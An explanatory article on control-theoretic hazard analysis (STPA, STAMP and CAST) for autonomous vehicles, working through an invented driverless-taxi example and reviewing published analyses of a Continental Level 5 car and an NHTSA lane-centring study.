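# Control-theoretic hazard analysis in the assurance of autonomous vehicles and other safety-critical robots

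## Why autonomous machines can be unsafe when nothing is broken

Control-theoretic hazard analysis is a family of methods for finding out how a machine could cause harm. Engineers describe the machine, and the people and organisations around it, as controllers that give commands and receive feedback. They then look for commands that would be dangerous, and for the reasons a controller might give them. The best-known method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) applies the same ideas to accidents after they happen. Both methods start from the observation that a machine can kill someone even when every part does what its makers specified. This matters a good deal for driverless cars, surgical robots and crewless ships, because software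 controls most of what they do and does not wear out or break as physical parts do.

### Losses, hazards and driving automation

A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system want to prevent. The example losses in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), which the software foundation Eclipse reprints, range from death and injury to vehicle damage, a failed mission and dissatisfied customers.

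In STPA, a hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions in the surroundings. (ISO standards use the word differently.) A car that follows another too closely is in a hazardous state even if no crash occurs, because the car in front may brake hard. The definition places the hazard in the system rather than its surroundings because the designer can influence the gap but cannot stop the other driver from braking.

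*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, provides the basic vocabulary for road vehicles. It sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Levels 1 and 2 the car helps with steering, speed or both, but a person still drives. At Levels 3 to 5 an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, though at Level 3 a person must take over when the system asks. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, draws its main line between Levels 0 to 2, where the driver must stay fully engaged, and Levels 3 to 5.

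SAE's automation levels depend on the role the design gives the person, regardless of what the person actually does. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. The safety of a Level 2 car depends partly on the driver's attention, so a hazard analysis has to cover how that attention lapses, whereas a Level 4 car has to operate safely without a person's help.

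However, the system has to cope only within its operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developer designed it. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for one neighbourhood in good weather. An ODD can be very small. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) restricts cars that park themselves to parking areas and a maximum of 30 km/h.

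### Three older methods

Three methods of looking for hazards, all much older than driverless cars, recur throughout the literature on STPA. A hypothetical driverless car can illustrate all three. It has one camera, one computer and two hydraulic brake circuits, either of which can stop the car by itself.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists every component, each way it can fail, and what each failure would do to the rest of the machine. One row for a car might record that a brake hose leaks, that pressure in its circuit falls, that the other circuit must then stop the car alone, and that a pressure sensor would reveal the leak. Analysts commonly score each row for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and deal with the worst rows first. The method covers individual parts thoroughly, but it usually considers one failure at a time, so it can miss harm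 that occurs only when two failures combine.

Fault tree analysis (FTA) works backward from a single unwanted event, here "the car does not stop for a pedestrian". The analyst asks what could cause that event, then what could cause each of those causes. An "or" gate joins causes that are each enough on their own, and an "and" gate joins causes that must occur together. The analyst can also use the tree to calculate probabilities. If each brake circuit fails on one trip in 10,000, and the two fail independently, both fail on one trip in 100 million. But if both circuits draw fluid from a single reservoir that runs dry on one trip in a million, that shared cause is a hundred times more likely than the double failure, and an analyst who leaves it out of the tree will badly underestimate the danger.

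A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, starts from what the designers intend to happen. A team goes through the design piece by piece and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late" to each intention. If the intention is "the computer commands full braking when a person is in the road", "no" leads the team to consider a dead computer, "less" a braking command that is too weak, and "late" a computer that takes too long to recognise a person pushing a bicycle. The computer can be late even when nothing is broken. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, calls HAZOP very powerful because it considers deviations as well as failures.

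Even so, Leveson places all three methods in one tradition. Her opening chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013) describes them as treating an accident as a chain of events, each leading directly to the next. For example, the brakes fail, so the car does not stop in time, so it hits the car in front. If accidents happen this way, the remedy is to make the brakes more reliable or to put a barrier somewhere along the chain. Leveson thinks this was a reasonable simplification in the 1960s, when machines were electromechanical and testing could find most design errors, leaving mostly random hardware failures.

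### How a car with no faults hits a pedestrian

Give the invented car some specifications. The camera must detect a pedestrian at 40 metres. The computer must command full braking within half a second of that. The brakes must be able to slow the car at 6 metres per second squared on a dry road. The car travels at 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, and its stopping distance is the distance it covers before braking plus the distance it covers while braking:

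*d = vt + v² / 2a*

On a dry road, the car travels 8.3 metres while the computer reacts and 23.1 metres while braking, so it stops in about 31 metres, well short of the pedestrian. In rain, the tyres can provide only 3.5 metres per second squared of deceleration, and the stopping distance grows to 48 metres. The camera still detects the pedestrian at 40 metres, the computer still reacts in half a second, and the brakes still apply their specified force, but the car hits the pedestrian at about 27 km/h.

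Nothing in the car was broken, but it lacked a rule limiting its speed based on the range of its camera and the grip of the road (in this rain, to about 54 km/h). Such a rule doesn't belong to any single component, so a team that checks components one by one can pass them all without noticing that it is missing.

Accidents of this kind have happened for decades. Leveson's 2004 paper, *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, recounts one at a chemical plant in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave every control as it was if any fault occurred in the plant. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as its requirements specified. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor,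 and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

The crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw, which Leveson's handbook co-author Thomas uses in his teaching, is a closer parallel to the car in the rain. Software on the A320 prevented the thrust reversers, which help to slow the aircraft on the runway, from deploying in flight. To detect a landing, it checked for 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing gear strut and for wheels turning at 72 knots or more. At Warsaw the aircraft landed in a crosswind, one side first, and its wheels skimmed over water on the runway. The software blocked the reversers until nine seconds after touchdown, and the pilots could not override it. The aircraft ran off the runway and caught fire.

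An analyst can write "speed too high for the wet" into a fault tree, and good analysts do such things. The complaint about the older methods is that they lead people to look for failures. Leveson mentions the many fault trees that contain a box labelled "Software Fails", which gives a programmer nothing to fix, since the software in these accidents ran as its designers intended. Only comparisons between the methods can show how much this matters in practice.

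### Accidents as failures of control

The 2004 paper proposed a different account of accidents, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which Leveson developed further in her 2012 book, *Engineering a Safer World*. Its first premise is that safety is a property of a whole system. Engineers can test a valve on a bench to measure its reliability, which is the probability that it will meet its specification over a given time under given conditions. The test cannot establish whether the valve is safe, because the same valve may be harmless in one plant and deadly in another.

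On this account, constraints on a system's behaviour keep it safe. For example, the pressure in a reactor must stay below some value, and a car must be able to stop within the distance it can see. Accidents happen when nothing adequately enforces those constraints, whether because a part broke, something outside disturbed the system, or working parts interacted badly. Broken parts are therefore still one cause among several, and Leveson (2026) describes STAMP as an extension of the older view.

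Controllers enforce a system's safety constraints. A controller sends commands to a process, receives feedback from it, and chooses the next command using its process model, which is its representation of the process's current state. In software this model may be a few variables, and in a person it is a belief. If the model doesn't match the actual state, the controller can give a command that is reasonable according to the model but dangerous in reality. The software of NASA's Mars Polar Lander interpreted sensor noise as a sign that the spacecraft had reached the surface of Mars, so it failed to control the descent.

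STAMP departs most sharply from ordinary engineering practice by also counting managers, companies and regulators as controllers. Leveson's main example in 2026 is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with ethylbenzene, which they and the plant's designers believed could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had supported this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. Gas built up. An automatic device closed the gas discharge to keep liquid out of the flare, but this also trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded. The protective devices had all worked as designed. Managers had let operators without the necessary experience write the start-up instructions and had put people without start-up training in charge. The Dutch inspectors, short of resources,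 had mostly confirmed that Shell had the right procedures on paper.

The case is persuasive, but the STAMP analysis organizes facts that careful investigators at the Dutch Safety Board had already found without using STAMP. Leveson herself praises them for going well beyond a list of failures.

Leveson's argument against event chains is stronger on the choice of a cause. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot who wanted a radio beacon called Rozo typed "R" into the flight computer. That letter belonged to another beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. These events are undisputed, but Leveson lists seven explanations that would each link them, including a pilot who did not check the new course, a chart and a computer that used different identifiers for one beacon, an airline that had not warned its crews about duplicates,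 and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. An investigator who follows the chain backwards has to stop somewhere, and one who wants somebody to blame tends to stop at the pilot. Leveson would include all seven explanations in the investigation.

STAMP still requires such choices. Analysts must decide which managers and regulators to include in the diagram, how much detail to give each, and which constraints they should have enforced, so two competent teams may well draw different diagrams.

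### From finding hazards to calling a machine safe

Hazard analysis, assurance and certification are easy to confuse. Hazard analysis is the search for what could go wrong. Assurance uses hazard analysis, tests, simulations and operating records to build justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. Certification is a formal decision that a system meets the requirements for a particular use, and someone must sign it.

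Assurance often takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide regulation for driverless vehicles, which is built around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation also requires a safety management system, meaning the processes by which a manufacturer manages safety throughout a product's life, and these systems must be audited (UN News, 2026). The draft rules set no single numerical threshold for performance, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), so a great deal depends on the quality of the argument.

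Who judges that argument depends on the country. Europe uses type-approval, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle or system before anyone may sell it. Under the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, approval authorities or their technical services assess the automated driving system against technical specifications. The United States uses self-certification, in which manufacturers declare that their vehicles comply with the federal safety standards. The regulator, NHTSA, acts mainly afterwards, collecting crash reports and sometimes opening an investigation if it suspects a defect.

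Leveson argues that assurance comes too late if it begins after a design is finished, because changes then cost so much that everyone involved hopes not to find a serious problem, and the exercise becomes a formality. She cites the Royal Air Force Nimrod that crashed at Kandahar in 2006. The inquiry concluded that the assurance work had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe, when its aim should have been to find features that might make it unsafe. Leveson recommends analysing hazards from the first sketch onwards, so that safety is built into the design.

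That is a good reason for designers to use STPA. It is less clear whether STPA gives an approval authority what it needs. Suppose that one analysis of a driverless car finds 100 ways in which the car could cause harm and an STPA finds 300. If the extra 200 are real, the designers can now deal with them, but the authority still does not know how many remain undiscovered, how often the known ones will arise on actual roads, or whether the remedies work. STAMP offers little help with frequency, because Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints rather than by the probability and severity of failures. Evidence that these methods find more hazards on paper is therefore not enough, and it also has to be shown whether finding more gives anyone grounds to call a machine safe enough, which is a harder question.

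## How a control-loop hazard analysis is carried out

STPA has four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and write loss scenarios that explain how those actions could happen. Leveson and Thomas teach the steps using an airliner's wheel brakes as the example. The invented example used here, a driverless taxi at the kerb, is easier to follow.

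This example covers only the moments between a passenger sitting down in a self-driving taxi on a city street and the taxi joining the traffic. The driving software has to choose between pulling away and staying where it is. A remote assistant in a control room some kilometres away watches video from this taxi and several others, and can send them instructions. The example is narrow because Berger (2024), in *STPA Guide*, written at the Finnish research centre VTT, advises beginners to pick a small case and leave out such things as maintenance and restarts, since even a narrow system produces a long analysis.

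### Losses and hazards

Two losses are enough for the taxi:

- L-1: death or injury
- L-2: damage to the taxi or to other property

Three hazards can lead to them:

- H-1: the taxi comes too close to a person, a vehicle or another obstacle (L-1, L-2)
- H-2: the taxi moves while someone could fall out of it or get dragged along (L-1)
- H-3: the taxi blocks the way of an emergency vehicle (L-1)

The labels in brackets show which losses each hazard can cause, so engineers can later trace a requirement back to the losses it is meant to prevent. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards at this level, and they warn against listing causes as hazards. A team that starts from "brake failure", which concerns a single component, will tend to overlook other ways a taxi can come too close to somebody. "The taxi drives unsafely" is also unsuitable because the list of hazards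 is supposed to define what "unsafe" means.

Analysts derive a system-level safety constraint by inverting a hazard. H-1, for example, becomes the requirement that the taxi keep a safe distance from people, vehicles and obstacles. Analysts can also add constraints for when prevention fails. If the taxi blocks an emergency vehicle, for instance, the blockage must be detected and the way cleared. They don't name a device such as a siren detector in this constraint, because doing so this early could rule out a better one.

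The choice of losses affects every later step of the analysis. If the company also counted "the passenger does not arrive" as a loss, it would have to treat staying at the kerb as hazardous even on an empty street.

### Drawing the control structure

In the diagram, each controller is above the things it controls, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. The body of the taxi is at the bottom, with its motor, brakes, steering and doors, which the driving software commands. The remote assistant is above the software and can tell it to hold or to pull away. The taxi company is above her, and it writes her instructions and sets how many taxis she watches at once. A regulator above the company can withdraw its permit.

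A downward arrow represents the authority to give instructions, but those instructions may not always be carried out. For example, the software may reject an instruction to pull away, and the designers may well have intended it to.

Leveson and Thomas describe several ways to arrange two controllers, each with its own weakness. If the assistant and the software both command the brakes directly, either can stop the taxi quickly, but each may rely on the other to do it. If all her instructions pass through the software, the division of work is clearer, but she acts more slowly and depends on the software. The design could also let her bypass the software in an emergency. The invented company sends all her instructions through the software. It also gives her a "disregard obstacle" command, because the taxi sometimes stops for plastic bags.

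The next task is to work out what each controller needs to know. Engineers start from its responsibilities and derive the contents of its process model, and from those the feedback that keeps the model accurate. For the driving software, the result might look like this:

| Responsibility | What the software must know | Possible feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Hold while a door is open | State of each door | Latch switches |
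| Hold unless the path is clear | People in the path, and any part of it that is hidden | Cameras, laser scanner |
| Join traffic only when there is room | Distance and speed of approaching vehicles | Rear radar, cameras |
| Make way for emergency vehicles | Whether one needs the space | Microphones, cameras, control room |

The diagram can expose faults before anyone analyses any commands. Suppose the assistant's screen shows only the view ahead and the taxi's position on a map. She has the authority to send the taxi off, but she receives no information about the doors or the traffic coming from behind.

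### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

Pulling away is what taxis are for, so the command can't be unsafe in itself. It becomes unsafe in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of unsafe control action, and the pull-away command can provide an example of each:

- The software does not give the command when an ambulance needs the space.
- It gives the command while a door is open. This type also covers a command of the wrong size or direction, such as accelerating too gently for the gap in the traffic.
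- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order, for instance a moment before the door latches.
- It stops too soon or continues too long. The taxi might give up halfway and sit across the lane, or keep accelerating after someone steps out.

An entry belongs in the analysis even if a safeguard exists. An emergency braking system might fail to save a pedestrian, and even if it worked, nobody would deliberately design the software to drive towards people and rely on emergency braking to avoid hitting them.

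The handbook's claim that these four categories are "provably complete" applies only to the types of unsafe control action. A controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives has a timing and perhaps a duration. An analyst can still miss contexts in which the command is dangerous.

### Twenty-four contexts

In his MIT dissertation, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas developed the context table, a more systematic way to search for unsafe commands. The analyst chooses the variables that affect whether a command is safe, lists the possible values of each, and examines every combination.

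The taxi has four variables. The door is open or closed, where "closed" means latched. Whether a person is in the path can be yes, no or unknown. The gap in the traffic is adequate or inadequate. An emergency vehicle either needs the space or doesn't. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 contexts. The software can give or withhold the command in each, so a full table has 48 rows.

Leveson and Thomas insist that the context describe the actual state of the world, not the controller's beliefs, because false beliefs are causes and belong to the next step. A person is either in the path or not, so the values "yes", "no" and "unknown" have to describe what the taxi's sensors are in a position to see. "Yes" means a person is in the visible part of the path. "No" means the whole path is in view and empty. "Unknown" means the visible part is empty but something, perhaps a parked van, hides the rest. Defined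 this way, "unknown" is part of the actual state of the world, and the software can be wrong about it.

Two rules fill in the table:

1. Moving is unsafe if the door is open, if the person variable is "yes" or "unknown", or if the gap is inadequate.
2. Staying is unsafe if an emergency vehicle needs the space.

STPA is a worst-case analysis, so a hidden path counts as unsafe because a child could be behind the van. Under the first rule, moving is safe only when the door is closed, the whole path is visibly clear and the gap is adequate. With those three conditions fixed, only the emergency vehicle can vary, so moving is safe in 2 of the 24 contexts and unsafe in the other 22. Under the second rule, staying is unsafe in 12 of the 24 contexts. Moving is safe in only one of those 12, so both choices are unsafe in the other 11.

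| Door, path and gap | Emergency vehicle needs the space | Contexts | Moving | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, clear and adequate | No | 1 | Safe | Safe |
| Closed, clear and adequate | Yes | 1 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Any other combination | No | 11 | Unsafe | Safe |
| Any other combination | Yes | 11 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Real tables can be much longer. *An STPA Primer* describes some with hundreds of rows, which analysts filled in using a handful of rules, and explains how a program can flag rows where two rules conflict or no rule applies. The taxi's 34 unsafe rows (22 for moving and 12 for staying) can be summarized in a few sentences, such as "the driving software gives the pull-away command while part of the path is hidden (H-1)".

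The 11 contexts in the last row matter most to the designers, because no rule for pulling away can resolve them. The ambulance is behind the taxi and the child is in front. The primer describes a similar conflict on a train. If fire breaks out while the train is moving, opening the doors is dangerous and so is keeping people inside. The primer proposes solving this outside the door controller, by letting passengers escape to the next carriage and making the brakes stop the train.

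The taxi's designers likewise have to act before the taxi stops. They could restrict pick-ups to places where an ambulance can still get past, and have the taxi check for sirens before it unlocks its doors. They also need a rule for when these precautions fail, perhaps that the taxi sounds a warning and stays still while anyone might be in its path. STPA shows that they need such a rule, but to choose one they have to judge which harm is worse.

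Context tables catch omissions. The primer reports that when its authors applied Thomas's method to tables they had earlier drawn up with expert review, they always found missing entries. But a table covers only the variables the analyst thinks to include. For example, a passenger's coat might be caught in the closed door. This possibility adds a fifth variable, which splits the two contexts in which moving was safe into four, two of which are unsafe.

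### From an unsafe action to a test

Engineers invert an unsafe control action, as they do a hazard, to get a constraint on one controller. Here, the driving software must not give the pull-away command while part of the path is hidden. As the primer points out, testing cannot verify a "must not", because a thousand correct departures don't prove that the next one will be correct. Engineers need other methods, such as formal analysis of the software's logic. The constraint also doesn't specify how quickly the software has to notice the van. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" (to be determined) wherever their own constraints need a number, and the designers have to supply it.

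The analyst develops loss scenarios by working backward from an unsafe control action to its causes. The controller may have broken down, its rules may be wrong, another controller may have sent it a bad command, or its process model may not match reality. The process model can be wrong because feedback is false, arrives late or never, or was not designed in, or because the controller misinterprets accurate feedback. In one of the handbook's examples, an airliner's wheels momentarily stop turning while the anti-skid system is working. The brake controller receives an accurate wheel speed of zero, treats the aircraft as stopped, and does not brake.

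Leveson and Thomas want complete stories here. They say the most common mistake is listing isolated factors such as "sensor failure" or "delay", which hides how factors combine and turns the exercise back into an FMEA. According to the primer, one person can draw up the tables for others to review, but several people should look for causes together.

### Three loss scenarios for the taxi

In the first scenario, the perception software reports "no person" when it should report "unknown". A delivery van is parked just ahead of the taxi and hides part of the lane. The perception software sends the driving software an empty list of detected objects. This can mean either that the sensors covered the whole path and detected nobody, or that they could not cover all of it. The driving software treats both cases as "no person". The door is closed and the gap is adequate, so the driving software gives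 the pull-away command. A child walks out from in front of the van when the taxi is already moving towards her (H-1).

Both programs met their specifications, and the fault lies in the information passed between them. Default values can cause a related fault. TCAS, the system that warns pilots of other aircraft nearby, starts up with settings for an aircraft on the ground, but pilots can restart it in the air, where those settings are wrong. A taxi whose software starts up with "no person" as its default would be dangerous for the same reason.

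The scenario leads to two requirements. The perception software shall report, for each part of the path, whether the sensors have viewed it in the last 0.2 seconds, and the driving software shall assume that any part not reported as viewed in that time is occupied. (The 0.2 seconds is an invented figure; engineers would derive the real one from walking speeds and stopping distances.) Testers can park a van at various distances, put a child-sized dummy behind it in half the runs, and check that the taxi reports the hidden area and holds. The taxi should behave the same in all runs at a given distance, since its sensors can't detect a dummy behind the van.

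With this solution, the taxi might never leave a busy kerb, because it treats every hidden area as occupied. The designers might let it creep forward until its sensors can see round the van. Creeping is a new command, so the analysts have to repeat the steps for it.

In the second scenario, the remote assistant's video is delayed. The taxi has stopped because its software can't identify something near the kerb, and it requests her help. Her video is usually 0.2 seconds old, but today the mobile network is congested and it is 1.5 seconds old. Nothing on her screen shows the delay. She sees a clear path and takes one second to respond, and her instruction takes another 0.3 seconds to reach the taxi. When the taxi pulls away, the view she relied on is 2.8 seconds old. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 3.9 metres in that time, enough to get from the pavement into the taxi's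 path.

A command can also be out of date by the time it is carried out. Leveson and Thomas describe a maintenance worker on a military aircraft who engaged a mechanical interlock to keep the bomb bay door from closing on him. While the interlock was engaged, people in the cockpit commanded the door to close. When he released the interlock several hours later, the door closed in response to the earlier command and killed him.

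The taxi's driving software shall reject a pull-away instruction if the assistant's video was more than 0.5 seconds old. The software shall also itself check the path immediately before moving, whatever the assistant has told it. This second requirement is necessary because, even with the usual delay of 0.2 seconds, her instruction takes effect 1.5 seconds after the scene she saw, and the pedestrian covers 2.1 metres in that time. Testers can verify both requirements by delaying the video by known amounts and sending a dummy across the taxi's path after the assistant has approved the departure.

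In the third scenario, the two controllers give conflicting commands. An ambulance comes up behind the taxi, and the assistant tells the taxi to pull away. The driving software has detected a cyclist about to pass, so it keeps the taxi stopped, but it doesn't report why. The assistant sees that the taxi hasn't moved and concludes that it has stopped for another plastic bag. She repeats the instruction and adds "disregard obstacle". The software deletes the cyclist from its process model and pulls out in front of him.

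This is one of the 11 contexts in which both choices are unsafe, and the assistant and the software were each trying to avoid a real hazard. Leveson and Thomas mention automation that blocks a command it classes as unsafe without the sender ever finding out. The taxi's software should therefore display its reason for refusing within, for example, half a second. "Disregard obstacle" should apply to one named object and never to a moving one. To test this, cyclists can pass at different speeds while an assistant repeats the command, and the taxi must stay stopped each time. Excluding moving objects makes the command less useful, because it can no longer be used for harmless ones such as a drifting plastic bag.

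Analysts also have to consider safe commands that have no effect. The software may correctly command the taxi to make way for the ambulance, but the taxi's wheels spin on ice. To cover security, analysts also ask how an attacker could cause the same problem, for example by deliberately delaying the assistant's video.

Each test now has a documented purpose. The parked-van test checks a requirement that came from the first scenario. That scenario explains an unsafe control action that leads to H-1, which can lead to a death. If the company changes the taxi's sensors, its engineers can follow these links to find the tests they need to repeat.

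### When to stop

According to the primer, analysts can stop breaking down a cause once they have found an effective remedy for it. This saves a great deal of work but doesn't establish that they have found all the causes. Leveson and Thomas call their guide to writing scenarios "almost surely incomplete", and standard STPA has no proof of completeness, even when the team is careful.

STPA gives no probabilities either. The taxi's table treats an open door and a waiting ambulance alike, although the first occurs at every stop and the second might occur once a year. Leveson distrusts such estimates, citing among her examples an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013 two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. That is good evidence against trusting that particular estimate, but a company with a few engineers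 and 300 scenarios still has to decide which to deal with first. Berger offers an optional extension for this purpose, a risk priority number like those used in FMEA. When a safety standard calls for estimates of likelihood, analysts have to get them from a source other than STPA.

### Software that learned its task

Driverless cars rely heavily on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than rules a programmer wrote. In the invented taxi, a network inside the perception software produces a list of labelled objects. An analyst can treat this network much like a sensor that may miss a person, report one late or report one who isn't there, then trace how the driving software responds to the error.

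The analysis is harder if one network turns camera images directly into steering and acceleration. Its millions of internal numbers may include something that serves as a process model, but engineers did not write a variable called "person in path" that they could simply look up.

The first three steps of STPA still work, because whether a control action is unsafe depends on the actual state of the street. Pulling away past a van that hides a child is unsafe whatever is inside the controller, so the constraint against it still holds, and testers can check the taxi against it from the outside.

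The fourth step works less well for a trained network. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to stop at "flawed process model", since that gives designers nothing to fix. The analyst can suggest possible reasons for the flaw, such as that few of the training images showed children stepping out from behind vans, or that the network learned to pull away whenever the car in front does. But STPA cannot determine which of these hypotheses is true, or how often the network will go wrong on streets unlike those in its training. Finding out takes experiments on the network and a great deal of testing. Leveson and Thomas also say that engineers can check an automated controller's algorithm to make sure it doesn't simply assume its commands have worked, but that this is harder to rule out in a human mind. A trained network is closer to the human in this respect, because it is harder to check than a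 conventional algorithm.

An analyst using STPA can, however, extend the diagram to the people who make the network. Those who collect the training images and approve each new version are controllers too, and one of their unsafe control actions is to release a version without repeating the parked-van test. The remote assistant also needs to know about updates, because her idea of how the taxi behaves will be out of date if a new version changes what it stops for.

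Designers can also put a simple, hand-written check between the network and the motor that blocks the pull-away command unless every door is latched and the sensors have viewed the whole path. This check has an explicit process model, so analysts can examine it as usual. It is more convincing for the doors than for the path, because a latch switch is easy to interpret, while determining whether the road is in view may itself rely on a trained network.

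### CAST: the same reasoning backwards

Suppose the taxi in the first scenario hit the child. Investigators who use CAST identify the hazard and the constraint that nobody enforced, and they draw the control structure as it was that day, which may differ from the one in the company's manuals. For each controller, they then ask what it was responsible for, what it assumed to be true, what feedback led to that assumption, and why its action made sense in those circumstances.

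The driving software was responsible for holding the taxi until the path was clear. The list it received was empty, so its process model contained no person, and its rules produced the pull-away command. The remote assistant was responsible for helping when the taxi requested it, but the taxi sent no request because the software had registered no uncertainty. The perception engineers believed that the driving software dealt with hidden areas, while the driving software's engineers expected the perception software to report them. The company's safety manager had approved the taxi after 4,000 test departures without a collision, but did not know that none involved a parked van.

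MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture notes, warns investigators about hindsight bias, blame, narrow views of human error, and "root cause seduction". Finding a single root cause gives people the illusion of control, and they fix one symptom after another without changing the process that produces them. If an investigator of the taxi accident stopped at the empty list, they would have the company correct how the software reads it. Nobody would be responsible for checking what the two teams assumed about each other's work, and the next fault could appear in another message between the same two programs.

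*What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists CAST as one of four widely used methods that examine accidents from a systems perspective. Another of the four is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which Leveson and Thomas group with the old event-chain methods, so specialists disagree about which methods take a systems view.

Asking why an action made sense is the most valuable part of CAST and the hardest to answer with evidence. If the company kept good logs, investigators can read what was in the driving software's process model when it pulled away. To learn what the safety manager believed, they have to rely on documents and on interviews held after a child has been hurt, when everyone involved knows about the van and has reasons to remember things differently.

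## Published analyses of automated road vehicles

Published analyses of real designs are larger and much less tidy than the taxi example. The engineers report how many hazards they found and which requirements they derived from them, but seldom what happened to the vehicle afterwards.

### A driverless car at Continental

*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) analyses a car that the German supplier Continental was developing to drive everywhere with no human driver to fall back on (SAE Level 5). Two of the five authors worked at the University of Stuttgart and three at Continental.

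The car's sensors build a model of its surroundings. Planning software chooses a manoeuvre and then a trajectory, which is a series of time-stamped positions with a speed, acceleration and curvature for each. A motion controller turns the trajectory into torque requests for the steering, brakes and engine. In the control structure, the planning software is part of a "function platform", which issues the trajectory as its main command and receives feedback from the sensors.

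The team counted 24 losses (which they call accidents), 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 scenarios. One of their chains runs from a crash to a requirement:

- Loss: the car hits an object moving ahead of it on a highway.
- Hazard: the car loses steering control because it received a wrong value for its own longitudinal torque.
- Unsafe control action: the platform does not provide a valid trajectory while the car is driving too fast on a highway.
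- Loss scenario: the platform receives wrong signals from the backend, meaning remote servers, because communication is poor.
- Constraint: the platform shall receive correct data from the backend without delay.

The last line is a weak requirement because it only forbids the problem that the analysis correctly identified. No designer can guarantee that a mobile network will always deliver correct data on time, so the engineers still need to decide what the car does when the link drops. They might specify how old a trajectory can be before the motion controller stops using it, and how the car then slows down and where it stops. The time stamps would make such a rule fairly easy to write.

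The count of 176 hazards also calls for caution, because Leveson and Thomas would allow about ten. Several of the printed examples, such as "The AD vehicle receives wrong environmental model data", are causes that belong among the loss scenarios. Conversely, one of the printed scenarios only repeats the unsafe control action with some traffic added, and does not explain why the trajectory is missing.

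Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's team also rated the hazards under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers grade each hazardous event by its severity, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how easily a driver could control the outcome. These grades determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. The team gave loss of steering on a highway the top grade for severity, and also for uncontrollability because nobody is driving. They graded exposure to highway driving as only medium, which made the result ASIL C, whereas the next exposure grade up would have made it D.

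Abdulkhaleq and colleagues name no specific change to Continental's design. They call STPA "effective and efficient" but report neither working hours nor a second analysis of the same car, so they have no measurements to support either claim. They leave its practical benefits and limits to a future study with Continental's safety engineers.

### Lane centring and the driver who isn't watching

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) is a much more detailed analysis, carried out for the US government's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) at the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center. Lane centring steers a car continuously to keep it on a path within its lane. Cameras or other sensors detect the lane markings, and a control module compares the car's position and heading with the intended path, then sends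 a correction request to the steering system. The team studied a generic system, not any manufacturer's product.

The analysis combined HAZOP, STPA and a functional FMEA. The HAZOP applied seven guide words to 24 functions of the system and identified 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to a hazard. The analysis also used STPA to look for hazards, and then for unsafe control actions. It used both STPA and the functional FMEA to look for causes.

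The control structure includes the driver, the lane-centring module, the steering and braking systems, and other automated functions that can send the module requests. The STPA covers six commands: the module can adjust the car's position, switch itself on and switch itself off, and the driver can switch it on, switch it off and resume steering. The analysts filled in context tables for all six, much like the taxi's. Listing every unsafe cell would have produced a very long list with many overlaps, so they used the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, which merges entries that differ only in a condition that doesn't affect whether the command is unsafe. This left 48 unsafe control actions.

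The HAZOP and the STPA produced nearly the same vehicle-level hazards. The STPA added one, in which neither the driver nor the system is steering the car, and the analysts counted it under improper transfer of control between the driver and the system. The final list has five hazards.

The unsafe control action that most deserves attention is the system switching itself off when the driver is not engaged in driving, because this can leave nobody steering. Becker's team had assumed that lane centring at Levels 1 and 2 is designed to do this. Manufacturers want drivers to keep paying attention, so the system warns an inattentive driver and then disengages, within five seconds according to one owner's manual. But an inattentive driver is the person least able to take over. The team cites one study in which distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and others in which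 drivers needed about 10 seconds to get their attention back on the road. A car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres in 10 seconds.

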